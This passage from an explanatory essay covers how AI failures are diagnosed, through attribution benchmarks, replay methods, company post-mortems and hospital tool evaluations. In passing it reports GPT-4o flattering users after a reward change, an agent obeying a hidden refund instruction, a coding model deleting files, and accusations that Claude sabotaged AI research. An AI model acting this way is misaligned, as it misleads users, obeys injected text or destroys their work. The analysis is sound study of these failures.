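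Results on newer test sets vary widely. LongRCA's runs average 156 steps. TraceElephant, by Chen and colleagues, records what each agent received as well as what it produced. AFTraj and *Who&When Pro* contain many errors that researchers inserted.

| Test set | Failed runs tested | Best accuracy on the step | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | 46.7% | Luo and colleagues |
| LongRCA | 1,140 | 23.6% | Luo and colleagues |
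| TraceElephant | 220 | 33.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| AFTraj | 163 | 84.0% | Jin and colleagues |
| *Who&When Pro* | 1,251 | 91.4% | Jin and colleagues |

The method with the two highest figures trains a small network on the activations of a larger language model as that model reads the log. The network learns to rank the steps by how likely each is to be the decisive error. For AFTraj and *Who&When Pro*, it had trained on other runs from the same collection. For Who&When, it had trained on different data, and its accuracy was 41.6 per cent.

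Some of the wrong answers may be defensible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts marked every faulty step in 289 failed runs and differed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, for example, while another would accept an agent that starts by writing code. The paper concludes that models look worse at this task than they are because most test sets accept only one answer. That is probably part of the explanation, but the errors on LongRCA are large. The best method's answer was on average 35 steps away from the marked step, and it came within five steps in only 36 per cent of runs.

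Missing evidence also makes the faulty step harder to find. The Who&When dataset records what the agents wrote but not what they were given, and Chen and colleagues judge that this makes at least 21 per cent of its failures impossible to attribute reliably. On their own test set, adding the missing inputs and a description of the system raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 17 to 30 per cent. A hospital that keeps only its agents' final messages therefore makes failures harder to investigate.

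Models answer coarser questions more accurately. They correctly identify the responsible agent far more often than the faulty step, and they can be quite good at telling whether the agent is at fault at all. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that decides whether an agent failed a programming task because of its own mistake or a defect in the task. The system's agreement with human judges was 0.833, where 1 is full agreement, compared with 0.929 among the judges themselves.

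### Errors that researchers plant

*Who&When Pro* gets more reliable labels by creating the failures. The researchers replay the beginning of a successful run exactly, insert an error at a chosen step and let the agent continue. They know where the run went wrong because they put the error there, and the earlier steps come from a run that succeeded. They made 12,326 failed runs this way. The labels are still not perfect, since *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have several acceptable answers.

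A planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier to identify the faulty step from its wording. The classifier processed each step's reasoning in isolation, so it could not detect contradictions between steps, such as an agent claiming to have a book that an earlier step showed was missing. It still found the planted error in all 311 runs by an agent that plays text games, and in 95 per cent of 3,276 runs by another agent. GPT-4.1, given the whole run, found 58.8 per cent of the errors in the text games.

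The text-game runs contained an even simpler clue. In 310 of the 311, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error, a side effect of how the researchers had resumed the run. Xu and Gao trained small language models on these runs, and the models scored almost perfectly. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been trained on the runs, lost at most 9 points.

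Clues of this kind are less useful for natural failures, which agents produce by themselves. On AFTraj, a classifier that read only the words of the current step found 65.7 per cent of planted errors and 20 per cent of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1 per cent of the planted errors and 54.5 per cent of the natural ones. Some of the contrast comes from differences in the tasks, because all the programming failures in the test were planted and most of the natural failures came from other work. When only failures on the same kind of task were compared, the classifier's gap shrank from 46 points to about 12, which could be chance.

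Planted failures are also less complex than natural ones. The researchers insert one error, whereas an agent may make several mistakes that cause a failure only in combination. One method scored 91.4 per cent on planted errors but 41.6 per cent on Who&When, and the lower score is a better guide to how often it would find natural errors.

### Rerunning the failure

*Counterfactual replay* tests a diagnosis without relying on anybody's label. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, applied it to agents in a simulated back office of an online shop, which issued refunds, cancelled orders and wrote to customers. The test has five stages:

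1. A second model reads the failed run and names one step and one replacement action.
2. The software repeats the recorded actions up to that step and checks that every result matches the original.
3. It carries out the replacement action, and the original agent continues alone to the end. The software does this five times.
4. It returns to the same point, repeats the agent's original action and again lets the agent continue, also five times.
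5. It subtracts the second success rate from the first.

If Y is 1 for a successful rerun and 0 for a failed one, a is the original action at step t and a′ is its replacement, the score is

ρ(t, a′) = (1/5) Σ Y(t, a′) − (1/5) Σ Y(t, a)

The second term works like a placebo in a drug trial. Agents behave differently each time they run, so an agent that failed once may succeed on a rerun without any correction. When Canale and Soulis returned to a random step and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7 per cent of the reruns succeeded. Without this term, a useless diagnosis would get credit for those successes.

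In one failed run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and did not send a complete email. Seven of the thirteen diagnosing models replaced the email at step 43, and each had all five reruns succeed, compared with one of five under the placebo, for a score of 80 points. Another model changed a refund amount one step earlier. None of its reruns succeeded, compared with three of five under the placebo, so its correction apparently did harm.

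Grok 4.7 had the highest score, 51.3 points, across 62 failures that averaged 66 steps, but the differences among the thirteen models were too small to rank them. All thirteen models were unsuccessful on the same five failures. The agents that failed were deliberately small models, and Canale and Soulis could not find enough repeatable failures by a stronger agent to test whether those are harder to repair.

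These results count against the claim that nobody can find the cause when an AI system fails, because if replacing an action reliably rescues the run, that action was a cause of the failure. But a diagnosis can change when it is repeated. When Canale and Soulis had GPT-6 Luna diagnose the same 62 failures twice, it chose the same step both times in only 74 per cent of them.

Replay also requires an environment that the investigator can restore and a reliable test of success. The simulated shop provides both. A hospital can't unsend a message or take back an appointment another patient now has, so it would need a working copy of its calendar and records as they were on the day of the failure. It would also need to know what the agents should have done, so that it could tell whether a replay succeeded.

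### When later steps change too

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses replay without needing anyone to suggest a better action. The software returns to a step, lets the same agent choose again from the same information, and runs the task to the end. It repeats this many times. If the failure becomes less common, the original choice at that step may have mattered.

Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Rerunning only the step that issues the refund changes nothing, because the agent has already decided by then, but rerunning the decision might change the outcome.

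However, rerunning a step also reruns every step after it, so a step that didn't cause the failure can appear to have caused it. Suppose that only step 2 of a three-step run affects the outcome, and that the agent gets it wrong 60 per cent of the time. The agent got step 2 wrong in the failed run, so the failure rate with nothing changed is 100 per cent. Restarting from step 2 cuts the rate to 60 per cent. Restarting from step 1 does the same, because the agent then repeats step 2 as well. Restarting from step 3 leaves the rate at 100 per cent.

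Shah therefore picks the latest step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference, which here is step 2. This *point of commitment* may differ from the decisive error step, the earliest step whose correction would rescue the run. An agent that makes an early mistake may have several later chances to notice it, and the point of commitment is then the last of those chances.

Shah tested the method on small artificial models of a run where the cause of failure was known, and it found the right step. Such a test can show that the calculation works, but not how well the method would do on long runs by real agents, where each step may require many expensive reruns. The demonstrations also used mock tools, and the method does not cover real tools with lasting effects.

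### Failures that need two mistakes

In the hospital example, suppose the booking agent has instructions to compare dates of birth but skips the check. The second Anna Smith now loses her appointment because the records agent opened the wrong record (mistake A) and the booking agent skipped the check (mistake B). Either mistake alone would have been harmless.

Let v(S) be the probability of failure when the run contains only the mistakes in the set S. Then v(∅) = v({A}) = v({B}) = 0, and v({A, B}) = 1. Removing either mistake from the failed run prevents the failure, so each seems to bear all the responsibility, for a total of 200 per cent. But adding either mistake to a run without mistakes doesn't cause a failure, so each also seems to bear none.

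The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages over every order in which the mistakes could be added.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 1 |
| B, then A | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Shah ran this calculation on an artificial failure that needed two mistakes. In that case, choosing again did not always remove a mistake. The published total of 0.91 implies that each mistake came back 30 per cent of the time. If S now stands for the steps that keep their original mistakes while the agent takes the others again, v(∅) = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, v({A}) = v({B}) = 0.3 and v({A, B}) = 1. Each mistake's exact share is

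½ [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455

Shah's estimates from reruns were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and almost zero for a third, irrelevant step. The shares add up to 0.91 instead of 1 because 9 per cent of runs would fail even if the agent took both steps again.

The equal split is fair, but it does not show the hospital what to repair. Correcting A would prevent the whole failure, even though its share is only one half. Now suppose that either mistake alone would have caused a failure, as when an agent refunds the wrong amount and also writes to the wrong customer. Then v({A}) = v({B}) = v({A, B}) = 1, and the Shapley values are again one half each, but correcting only one mistake would not prevent failure, so the run has no decisive error step. Canale and Soulis suggest that some of the failures that defeated every model in their test combine independent mistakes in this way.

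A failure with joint causes therefore cannot be traced to a single step. Both of the hospital's mistakes were causes, and the hospital can improve the patient search, enforce the check on dates of birth, or do both.

### A rescue need not reveal the original cause

A correction that works every time may still not show where a failure began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. An investigator can fix the run by making the agent read the policy at step 5 or by entering the right amount at step 40. Both corrections pass their test, although the failure began at step 5.

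Some of the diagnosing models rescued runs without seeing the information the agent had missed. In 33 of the 62 failures, part of that information was in images, such as a handwritten delivery date. Two models that could read only text scored 42.4 and 39.4 points on these failures, about as well as the models that could see the images. In 17 of the 33, the agent had never opened an attachment, so a good correction often only had to get the agent to open it.

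Any successful correction fixes the run under investigation, but the choice of which step to correct matters more for later runs. If somebody corrects an agent's refund at step 40, the agent still has not read the policy and will probably get the next refund wrong too. A developer may prevent both failures by making the agent always read the policy first, but only new runs can show whether the change works. Luo and colleagues have not yet tested their own method this way, so it is unknown whether correcting the steps it flags would help agents complete more tasks.

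## How were the causes of failures in widely used AI products found?

A company whose chatbot has millions of users can look for the cause of a failure by reading its logs, comparing versions and undoing recent changes one at a time. It cannot restore the original conditions and replay the failure, as researchers can in a simulated shop. OpenAI and Anthropic have described such searches in several post-mortems, which are written accounts of what went wrong in an incident and why.

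### An update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff monitored usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's system prompt (its standing instructions) to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

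The rollback therefore started three days after the release was complete and four days before OpenAI published its analysis. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short notice published between the start of the rollback and the analysis, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The analysis gave a more complicated and less certain explanation.

In one stage of training, the model writes answers, software scores them with several *reward signals*, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It said each change "may have played a part" and the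 ratings "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

Changes that look harmless separately could together make a model favor flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores one point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 0.6, and any two leave it ahead by 0.2. With all three, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher. Developers who tested each change by itself would find nothing wrong, even though undoing any one of the three would fix the problem.

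To learn which changes mattered in the real update, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model with individual changes left out, and it reports no such experiment in its post-mortem. The rollback shows only that something in the update was responsible, because restoring the old version brought back more balanced answers.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, perhaps because it flattered them. None of the release tests measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

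### Three bugs on the servers behind Claude

In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when they had become more frequent and had not gone away. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the systems that run the models:

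- *Misrouting.* From 5 August, some ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of requests to the model Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to the way Anthropic spreads work across its servers made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, the share reached 16 per cent.
- *Corrupted output.* On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer.
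- *A compiler bug.* On 26 August, new code for choosing the next token triggered a hidden fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration.

Engineers exposed the compiler bug while fixing a different problem. In December 2024 they noticed that the most probable token occasionally disappeared, and they added a workaround. They later found that this could happen because some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens first. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had dealt with the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding the compiler bug, which sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results.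 Whether it did so depended on things like which operations ran before the shortcut and whether debugging tools were switched on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

A fault that affects few requests barely changes an average score. Suppose a model normally answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, but only 40 per cent when a faulty server handles them. On a test of 1,000 questions, if 0.8 per cent go to the faulty server, the score falls by about 0.3 points, well within the test's random error of about 1.3 points. If 16 per cent go there, the score falls by 6.4 points. Individual users can get much worse results than the average suggests. Claude's routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one person could get bad answers for a whole conversation while most people noticed nothing.

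Anthropic admits that it relied too heavily on noisy tests. Claude also often recovered from isolated mistakes, so the tests did not reveal them. The company's privacy rules limit when engineers may read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often could not see the exchanges they needed to reproduce the bugs.

Anthropic diagnosed the failures in its Claude models in stages. Its first public notice, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, covered 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1, ending on 28 August. Anthropic attributed them to an update of its serving software, which it had already rolled back for that model. But the corrupted output that affected Opus 4.1 on those dates continued on Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists two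 bugs as resolved on 9 September. On 12 September, 38 days after the first bug appeared, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models and announced that it had identified the root causes.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In early March 2026, Anthropic began to look into reports that Claude Code, its agent for programmers, had got worse. It published the results on 23 April in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Again there were three causes, this time in the product built around the model.

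The first was a deliberate choice to lower Claude Code's default effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts. Anthropic changed the default from high to medium on 4 March because long thinking could make the program look frozen. It had found in tests that medium effort made the work slightly less capable and the waits much shorter, but it misjudged how much users would mind the loss. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people left it at medium, and on 7 April the company restored the old default.

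The second cause was a bug in how the program managed its record of the conversation. That record normally includes the model's earlier reasoning, so that the model can see why it made each change to the code. On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change meant to make it cheaper to resume a session after more than an hour's break. The program was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back. Instead, it did so on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

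This bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they released a fix on 10 April. Anthropic describes resumed sessions as a corner case, but Willison (2026), responding to the post-mortem in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, estimated spending more time on them than on fresh ones.

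The third cause was a line in the system prompt. On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between actions and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

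This last experiment comes close to a clean intervention, since only the prompt changed. Anyone who runs many tests should expect a few low scores by chance, but chance is less likely to explain the same drop in two models. The result was also strong enough evidence to justify deleting the line, because doing so has almost no downside.

### Several causes, one vague decline

The three incidents developed at different speeds and had different causes.

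| | GPT-4o | Claude | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | Unease among some expert testers before release | Users' complaints in early August 2025 | Users' complaints in early March 2026 |
| First action | New system prompt on 27 April 2025, rollback from 28 April | Rollback for one model by 28 August | Clearer display of the effort setting, then the old default on 7 April |
| Time to a diagnosis | 7 days from release, and tentative | 38 days from the first bug | 47 days from the first change |
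| Layer at fault | Model weights, through the training rewards | Serving software | Settings, conversation record and prompt |
| Why tests missed it | No test for flattery | Noisy tests, and at first few affected requests | Narrow tests, and staff using different versions |

The overlap in the two Claude cases made the search much harder. In Claude Code, only the lower effort setting was active until 26 March. For the next twelve days, the bug in the conversation record was active as well. From 7 to 10 April only that bug remained, and after its fix none of the three problems affected an up-to-date copy until the new prompt arrived on 16 April. Users who always started fresh sessions never met the bug, and those who had chosen the high setting never noticed the change of default. Together, users' complaints made the product seem to get worse, then better, then worse again for no reason.

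Assuming a single cause can mislead an investigator here. If the engineers had restored the effort setting on 1 April and the complaints had continued, they might have concluded that the setting was harmless, even though it was one of two causes active at the time.

Users noticed all three problems before tests detected them, but were less good at locating them. In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, complained that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that Laurenzo had found it better in January. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes the audit behind the complaint, which covered 6,852 sessions and showed that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it to changing it straight away. Boris Cherny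 of the Claude Code team replied in a Hacker News discussion, StanAngeloff's *Issue*, that one February change only hid the model's reasoning on screen and did not affect the reasoning itself.

Laurenzo was right that something had gone wrong, but dated the trouble to updates in February, while the earliest change in Anthropic's post-mortem is from 4 March. Either the decline began later than it seemed or the post-mortem is incomplete. According to InfoQ, one user also reported that the word limits were still in the prompt after Anthropic announced their removal, and others complained that Claude Code hands some tasks to a smaller model without making this obvious.

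Engineers found the causes of both Claude failures by comparing servers, versions and prompts. The weights were not at fault, so researchers could have examined them with interpretability tools for months without finding anything to repair. These cases contradict the claim that nobody can find out why an AI system failed, which is the first step of the argument from an unknown cause. But customers could not see which server had handled a message, so a hospital using Claude in August 2025 might have rewritten its prompt repeatedly without result.

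Some failures happen only when more than one part of a system is at fault. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that the model GPT-5.6 had deleted people's files. Sottiaux said that, most often, the user had given the company's coding agent full access to the computer without the usual protections, and the model had then confused a temporary folder with the user's home folder. Either the protections or a more careful model would probably have saved the files.

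### Rolling back first

OpenAI rolled back the whole GPT-4o update before it could say which part was to blame, and it did not need to understand what the new weights were computing. Anthropic had confirmed the compiler bug on Haiku 3.5 and had seen compatible reports about Opus 3, and it rolled back the code on both. It also rolled back the code on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the bug there even after extensive investigation.

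These decisions suggest that people can act before they find a cause, at least when they can easily return to a good earlier version. But a quick rollback can miss part of the problem. Anthropic's first rollback ended the trouble for Opus 4.1, while Sonnet 4 users kept getting corrupted text for several more days.

An earlier version does not always help to find the cause, because some faults build up over several generations of a model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. In November 2025, staff found that the word "goblin" had become 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers after the release of GPT-5.1. This did not alarm them, but they looked again when the habit grew with GPT-5.4. The "Nerdy" personality, which users can choose for ChatGPT, produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent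 of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The staff then compared training answers that mentioned the creatures with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked. The habit had also spread to answers given without that personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused some of the model's own outputs as training examples. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which picked up the habit as well, and the company added an instruction against mentioning the creatures to the prompt of its coding agent.

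This diagnosis is firmer than the one for flattery, and it concerns a fault in the trained model itself. The investigators also had unusual advantages, because mentions of goblins are easy to count and most of them came from one small part of the product. Flattery is much harder to count, and the April 2025 update changed many things at once.

### The failures that companies do not explain

These cases cannot show how often companies find the cause of a failure, because companies choose which incidents to write about and have good reasons to prefer the ones they solved. The public usually learns little. In a routine notice from November 2026, *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had identified the cause of a rise in errors, and six minutes later that it had deployed a fix, but it did not name the cause in either message.

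Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex coding agents carried out more than 1,700 investigations into ChatGPT slowdowns in just over three months and found the root cause in over 600, or roughly 35 per cent. These figures give a rough idea of what post-mortems leave out, though some of the other investigations may have been prompted by false alarms. However, a company can measure speed to the millisecond, whereas a decline in the quality of answers is harder even to detect.

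OpenAI has published one inquiry that ended without a clear answer. Complaints about Codex increased around 15 September 2025, when the company released a new model for it, GPT-5-Codex. The company's own use of the product and its main statistics showed no immediate sign of a problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the Codex team's investigation. All OpenAI employees switched to the same set-up as outside users, engineers removed more than 60 optional settings to reduce the number of possible causes, and a small group spent a week only proposing and testing explanations.

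The team found several real but limited problems:

- Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and the team took it out of service.
- When a conversation grew too long, Codex replaced it with a summary, and its performance fell with each further summary. More sessions were reaching that point than before.
- A bug in the way the system restricted the model's choice of tokens made it switch languages in mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions.
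- After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted a file and created it again, which could go wrong if something interrupted it.

The team also ruled out some possible causes, including two months of changes to the prompt and the option to search the web. It did not find "a conclusive large issue" that would explain a steady decline, and it suggested that the smaller problems had combined with changes in how people used the product, such as connecting Codex to more outside tools. Part of the reported decline may not have been real. Willison notes that complaints about worsening models often turn out to be unfounded.

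The inquiry had missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside developer, johnzfitch, describes a security measure that removed certain settings from the user's environment before Codex started. Programs that Codex then launched could no longer find some fast mathematical libraries and switched to slow substitutes without warning. In one benchmark, a calculation took 2.71 seconds with the fault and 0.239 seconds without it. The developer reported the cause in January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

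That fault had shipped in version 0.43.0 on 1 October 2025. The Codex team had tested every version from 0.40 onwards without finding a decline, presumably because the fault appeared only on computers with particular set-ups. It can explain at most some of the complaints, which had begun about two weeks before it shipped. OpenAI kept Codex running throughout, repaired the problems it could find, and set up a permanent team to look for more.

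In another dispute, the two sides disagree about what kind of cause to look for. In late November 2026, several developers accused Claude of deliberately spoiling machine-learning projects. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers' AI projects* (2026) describes one who trained two image models, one with Claude's help and the other with help from Google's Gemini Neon. The developer presented the Gemini-assisted model as better, although it had run for 4,000 training steps and the Claude-assisted model for 24,000. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude to sabotage work. It also admitted that it had secretly limited some AI research on its model Claude Fable 5 for two days in June, and called this a mistake.

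A comparison of two projects cannot separate sabotage from ordinary errors or luck. A fairer test would give both models the same tasks many times, some in AI research and others equally difficult but on other subjects. If Claude did worse only on the AI research, the cause could still be in its weights or in a hidden restriction around them, and outsiders have no access to either.

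## Can an organisation tell whether the model or its use is to blame?

When an organisation buys an AI tool and the results disappoint, the tool may be inaccurate, the staff may be using it badly, or the organisation may be checking it against the wrong answers. A hospital that replaces an accurate tool because nobody reads its alerts, for example, will probably have the same trouble with the next one.

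### What a buyer can observe

A buyer can see the tool's outputs, which of them staff override, and what happens afterwards. It usually can't see the model's weights or training data, and if the vendor hosts the model, the buyer may not know when the vendor changes it.

Even the visible evidence is hard to interpret. A doctor who dismisses a warning may have recognised a false alarm, may have begun treatment an hour earlier, or may have stopped reading warnings. All three look the same in the log. Outcomes are known only later and depend on much besides the tool. To measure accuracy, someone has to decide the right answer in each case, which can be the hardest part.

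### High scores and disappointing pilots

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) describes how the radiology department of a large US hospital, given the name Urbanside, evaluated five AI tools. The researchers spent eleven months there in 2019, observed 31 evaluation meetings and studied 23 managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists. The managers chose the tools largely for their reported accuracy, then tested each against the judgement of the hospital's own experts.

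| Tool | Reported score (1 is perfect) | Developers' source of right answers | Urbanside's source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | One of four experts, revised by a specialist | One senior specialist |
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies | Mostly one radiologist |
| Chest X-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Two radiologists in agreement |
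| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist |

All five tools fell short of expectations in these pilots. One manager said of the brain-tumour tool's outlines, "It takes half the scalp with it."

The managers first looked for the fault in the tools and found limitations. The ultrasound tool based its answer on two cropped images and ignored clinical information that radiologists consider important. But the managers also began to doubt the answers treated as correct. The radiologists who had read mammograms for the developers had not looked at the patients' earlier images, which would count as malpractice in ordinary work. When the managers projected one of their own reference outlines of a brain tumour on a screen, they found patches that looked wrong but could not agree on how to draw a better outline.

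For the two breast tools, the hospital's yardstick was probably worse than the developers', because a biopsy is better evidence of cancer than one radiologist's opinion. A poor yardstick can make a good tool look bad. Suppose a tool correctly classifies scans as normal or abnormal 95 per cent of the time, and the radiologist who marks the test is right 85 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

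0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.815

The tool appears to be right 81.5 per cent of the time, although it is more accurate than the radiologist it is tested against. The test can also overstate accuracy, since a tool that has learned to copy this radiologist's mistakes could score 100 per cent and be right only 85 per cent of the time. A 15 per cent error rate for the radiologist is plausible, as Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that puts diagnostic errors at 10 to 20 per cent of cases.

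Urbanside never established how accurate the tools were, but it still took three of them forward. The managers thought their existing ways of measuring tumours and bone age were so unreliable that even a flawed tool might help. They accepted errors from the chest tool because it only changed the order in which radiologists read X-rays. They could not identify a benefit from the two breast tools that would justify the risk of new errors, and the future of those tools remained unclear.

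### One sepsis model with many scores

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of patient-record software, released a model that repeatedly scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital chooses. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

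The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes an independent test by the university's researchers, published in 2021. They studied 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The researchers measured 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

At the university's threshold, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of the total. It flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709, or 67 per cent. Staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

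Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the gap to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and had dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores produced after clinicians had acted. Singh thinks Epic's definition is of little use to hospitals or patients, though he does not consider the company's analysis wrong.

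*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the timing matters. It scored the same model in three ways on 77,582 stays at the same hospital.

| Predictions that count | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
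| Only those that also came before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The "signs of treatment" included blood tests that doctors order when they suspect sepsis. In 84.8 per cent of the sepsis cases, at least one such sign came before the patient met the criteria. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor had already spotted the problem. Such a prediction improves the AUROC but gives the doctor no new information. Part of the fall to 0.47 may instead have occurred because the record contains less information so early in a patient's stay.

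The mix of patients may matter too. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports a comparison of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick people.

These explanations can all be true, and they do not separate neatly into faults in the model and faults in the measure used to judge it. If a developer trains a model to predict when doctors will act, that measure of success is built into the model. A hospital that wanted earlier warnings had bought a tool designed for a different goal.

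### The redesigned model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of algorithm, learns from the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis, and can be trained on each hospital's own records. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on the same patients, in 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. With thresholds set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old version.

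The comparison rules out an easier group of patients as the reason for the improvement. It can't show which part of the redesign helped, because Epic changed several things together and all four health systems had tuned the new version to their own records. It may also overstate the new version's performance somewhat, because staff saw the new version's alerts while the old version ran silently in the background. The study's definition of sepsis required antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so an alert that prompted a doctor to order both could be more likely to be counted as correct. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests this effect was small.

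Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that problem by hiding the new version's scores from staff. They tested it in 198,494 encounters at a Massachusetts health system, using three established definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 and the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94. The model and the patients were the same each time, so the whole difference comes from the definition.

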